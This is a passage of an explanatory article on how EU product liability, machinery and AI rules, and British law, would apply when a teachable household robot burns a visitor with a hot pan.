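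Under European Union law, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider how any ability to learn after the sale affects that safety. The law's preamble adds that a manufacturer who designs a product "with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable if that behaviour causes harm. Warnings alone don't make a defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes lapses of concentration. A warning in the manual to keep hot pans away from doors would therefore not be enough to protect the manufacturer.

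The maker could reply that nothing unexpected happened, because the robot took exactly the route its owner had shown it. The visitor could answer that the owner never taught it to keep going with a person in the way. The visitor's argument seems stronger, because people can reasonably expect a household robot not to touch someone with a hot pan, whatever route it has learned. But no court has yet decided how much safety the public may expect from a robot that its owner can teach.

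Normally, a manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the sale. This defence fails if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, and the preamble expressly includes machine-learning algorithms. A product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates for it. A manufacturer that updates its robots every week would struggle to argue that they were outside its control.

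The supplier of the pre-trained model counts as the manufacturer of a component. If a defect in the model made the robot defective, the visitor could claim the full amount from either company. The supplier can avoid liability by proving that the defect was due to the robot's design or to the maker's instructions. It might argue, for example, that it built the model for cold objects but the maker let owners use it with hot ones.

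If the robot was defective, the owner's part in the accident doesn't reduce what the maker owes the visitor. Neither does the part played by an intruder who exploits a security hole. The maker also can't use its terms of sale to avoid liability to the visitor by shifting responsibility for taught behaviour onto the owner. But the European Union's directive doesn't change national negligence law, so the visitor might also sue the owner for letting the robot carry hot pans with guests around. National law also decides whether the maker can recover some of the money from the owner.

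### When a lesson makes someone a manufacturer

The directive treats a person as a product's manufacturer if they *substantially modify* it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service commercially. Where product safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the original risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a hazard, changes the nature of a hazard or increases the risk.

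An owner who teaches her own robot at home doesn't meet the commercial condition, but a café owner might. The café owner could argue that the maker sold the robot to be taught and so consented to the change, which would bring the change within the maker's control. Under the preamble, a maker doesn't consent merely by leaving it technically possible to connect other components. The preamble doesn't settle whether a maker who sells a teachable robot consents to everything people teach it.

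Small changes to the facts can produce a different result:

| Change to the case | Likely effect under the directive |
|---|---|
| The pan burns the owner instead of the visitor | A court may reduce or refuse her compensation if she was at fault |
| The burn happens in a café whose owner taught the robot | She might count as the manufacturer, if her lessons were a substantial modification outside the maker's control |
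| The owner downloaded the skill as free, open-source software that a stranger shared outside any business | The directive doesn't apply to the stranger's software, but the maker may still be liable for a defective robot |
| The maker proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of science | The maker escapes liability, unless the member state has ruled out this defence |
| The robot reached the market before 9 December 2026 | The older directive of 1985 applies |

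The visitor could find any of this hard to prove because he knows nothing about the lessons. If he can make his claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and if the maker doesn't comply, the court presumes that the robot was defective. If the case is still too complex for him to prove, for instance because it involves machine learning, he may only need to show that a defect is likely.

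These rules cover evidence held by the two sides in the lawsuit. The preamble lists disclosure by third parties among the matters the directive doesn't regulate. If the robot keeps its recordings at home to protect the owner's privacy, and the visitor sues only the maker, the owner may hold the best evidence without being part of the case.

### Machinery rules and the AI Act

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, sets conditions for selling a machine, whereas liability law deals with harm after it has happened. According to DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, there is no transitional phase in which makers can choose between the old rules and the new. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, counts the regulation's treatment of self-evolving behaviour among its central features.

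The maker's risk assessment must include hazards that are foreseeable at the time of sale as part of the machine's intended evolution. A maker can easily foresee that the owner of a teachable kitchen robot will teach it to carry something hot. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* also requires an outside body to assess learning components that perform a safety function. This includes the software that stops the robot for people, if that software keeps learning. Makers therefore have a good reason to keep the stopping function fixed and let only the carrying skill learn.

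The regulation may not cover the robot in this kitchen. It excludes household appliances intended for domestic use, other than electrically operated furniture, if the European Union's low-voltage or radio-equipment rules apply to them. It is debatable whether a mobile robot with an arm is a household appliance. The Chinese company AiMOGA says its humanoid has a machinery safety certificate (Francis, 2025, *AiMOGA humanoid robot becomes first to achieve European certification*), but one company's certificate doesn't settle how to classify a robot sold for kitchens. If the exclusion applies, the maker still has duties under the General Product Safety Regulation, which Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) dates to December 2024. The visitor's liability claim doesn't depend on the classification.

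Under the AI Act, someone who substantially modifies a high-risk AI system can take over the legal duties of its provider, the company responsible for it. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists what the original provider must then give the new one, including technical documentation, access for testing, and information about known limitations and failure modes. A café owner who became a provider this way would badly need that help.

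Under the Omnibus, however, only a few of the AI Act's articles still apply directly to robots that count as machinery. The European Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, and the article on new providers is not among them.

The Machinery Regulation defines a substantial modification more narrowly. A change qualifies only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it, it creates a hazard or increases a risk, and it makes new protective measures necessary, such as guards that require changes to the existing safety control system. A new route for pans would probably not qualify if the manufacturer had planned for owners to teach routes.

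EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the duties without removing them, and adds that much depends on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus has also postponed the AI Act's own high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. If the pan burned the visitor in 2027, these duties and the new machinery requirements might not apply yet.

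### Britain and the safety standards

The maker would be better protected in Britain, where the Consumer Protection Act 1987 follows the EU's older rules. The Act gives the maker a defence if the defect did not exist when it supplied the product, with no exception for software that changes afterwards. The maker could argue that the robot was safe until its owner taught it the route past the door. The visitor would have to point to a defect that was there from the start, such as a missing heat sensor or a learning system without adequate limits. It is also doubtful whether the Act covers a model supplied purely as software.

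Technical standards could help courts in either place decide what counts as a safe teachable robot. Compliance Gate's *List of Products covered by the Machinery Regulation* names ISO 10218 for industrial robots and ISO 13482 for service robots. The industrial standard limits an arm to 250 millimetres per second while someone programs it by hand at close range. This protects the person teaching the robot but not someone who is near it later, when it runs at full speed. EUROGIP reports that the Machinery Regulation has no harmonised standards on AI yet. A court therefore has no agreed figure for how far a robot must keep a hot pan from a person, or for how many test runs a newly taught skill needs before the robot uses it around guests.
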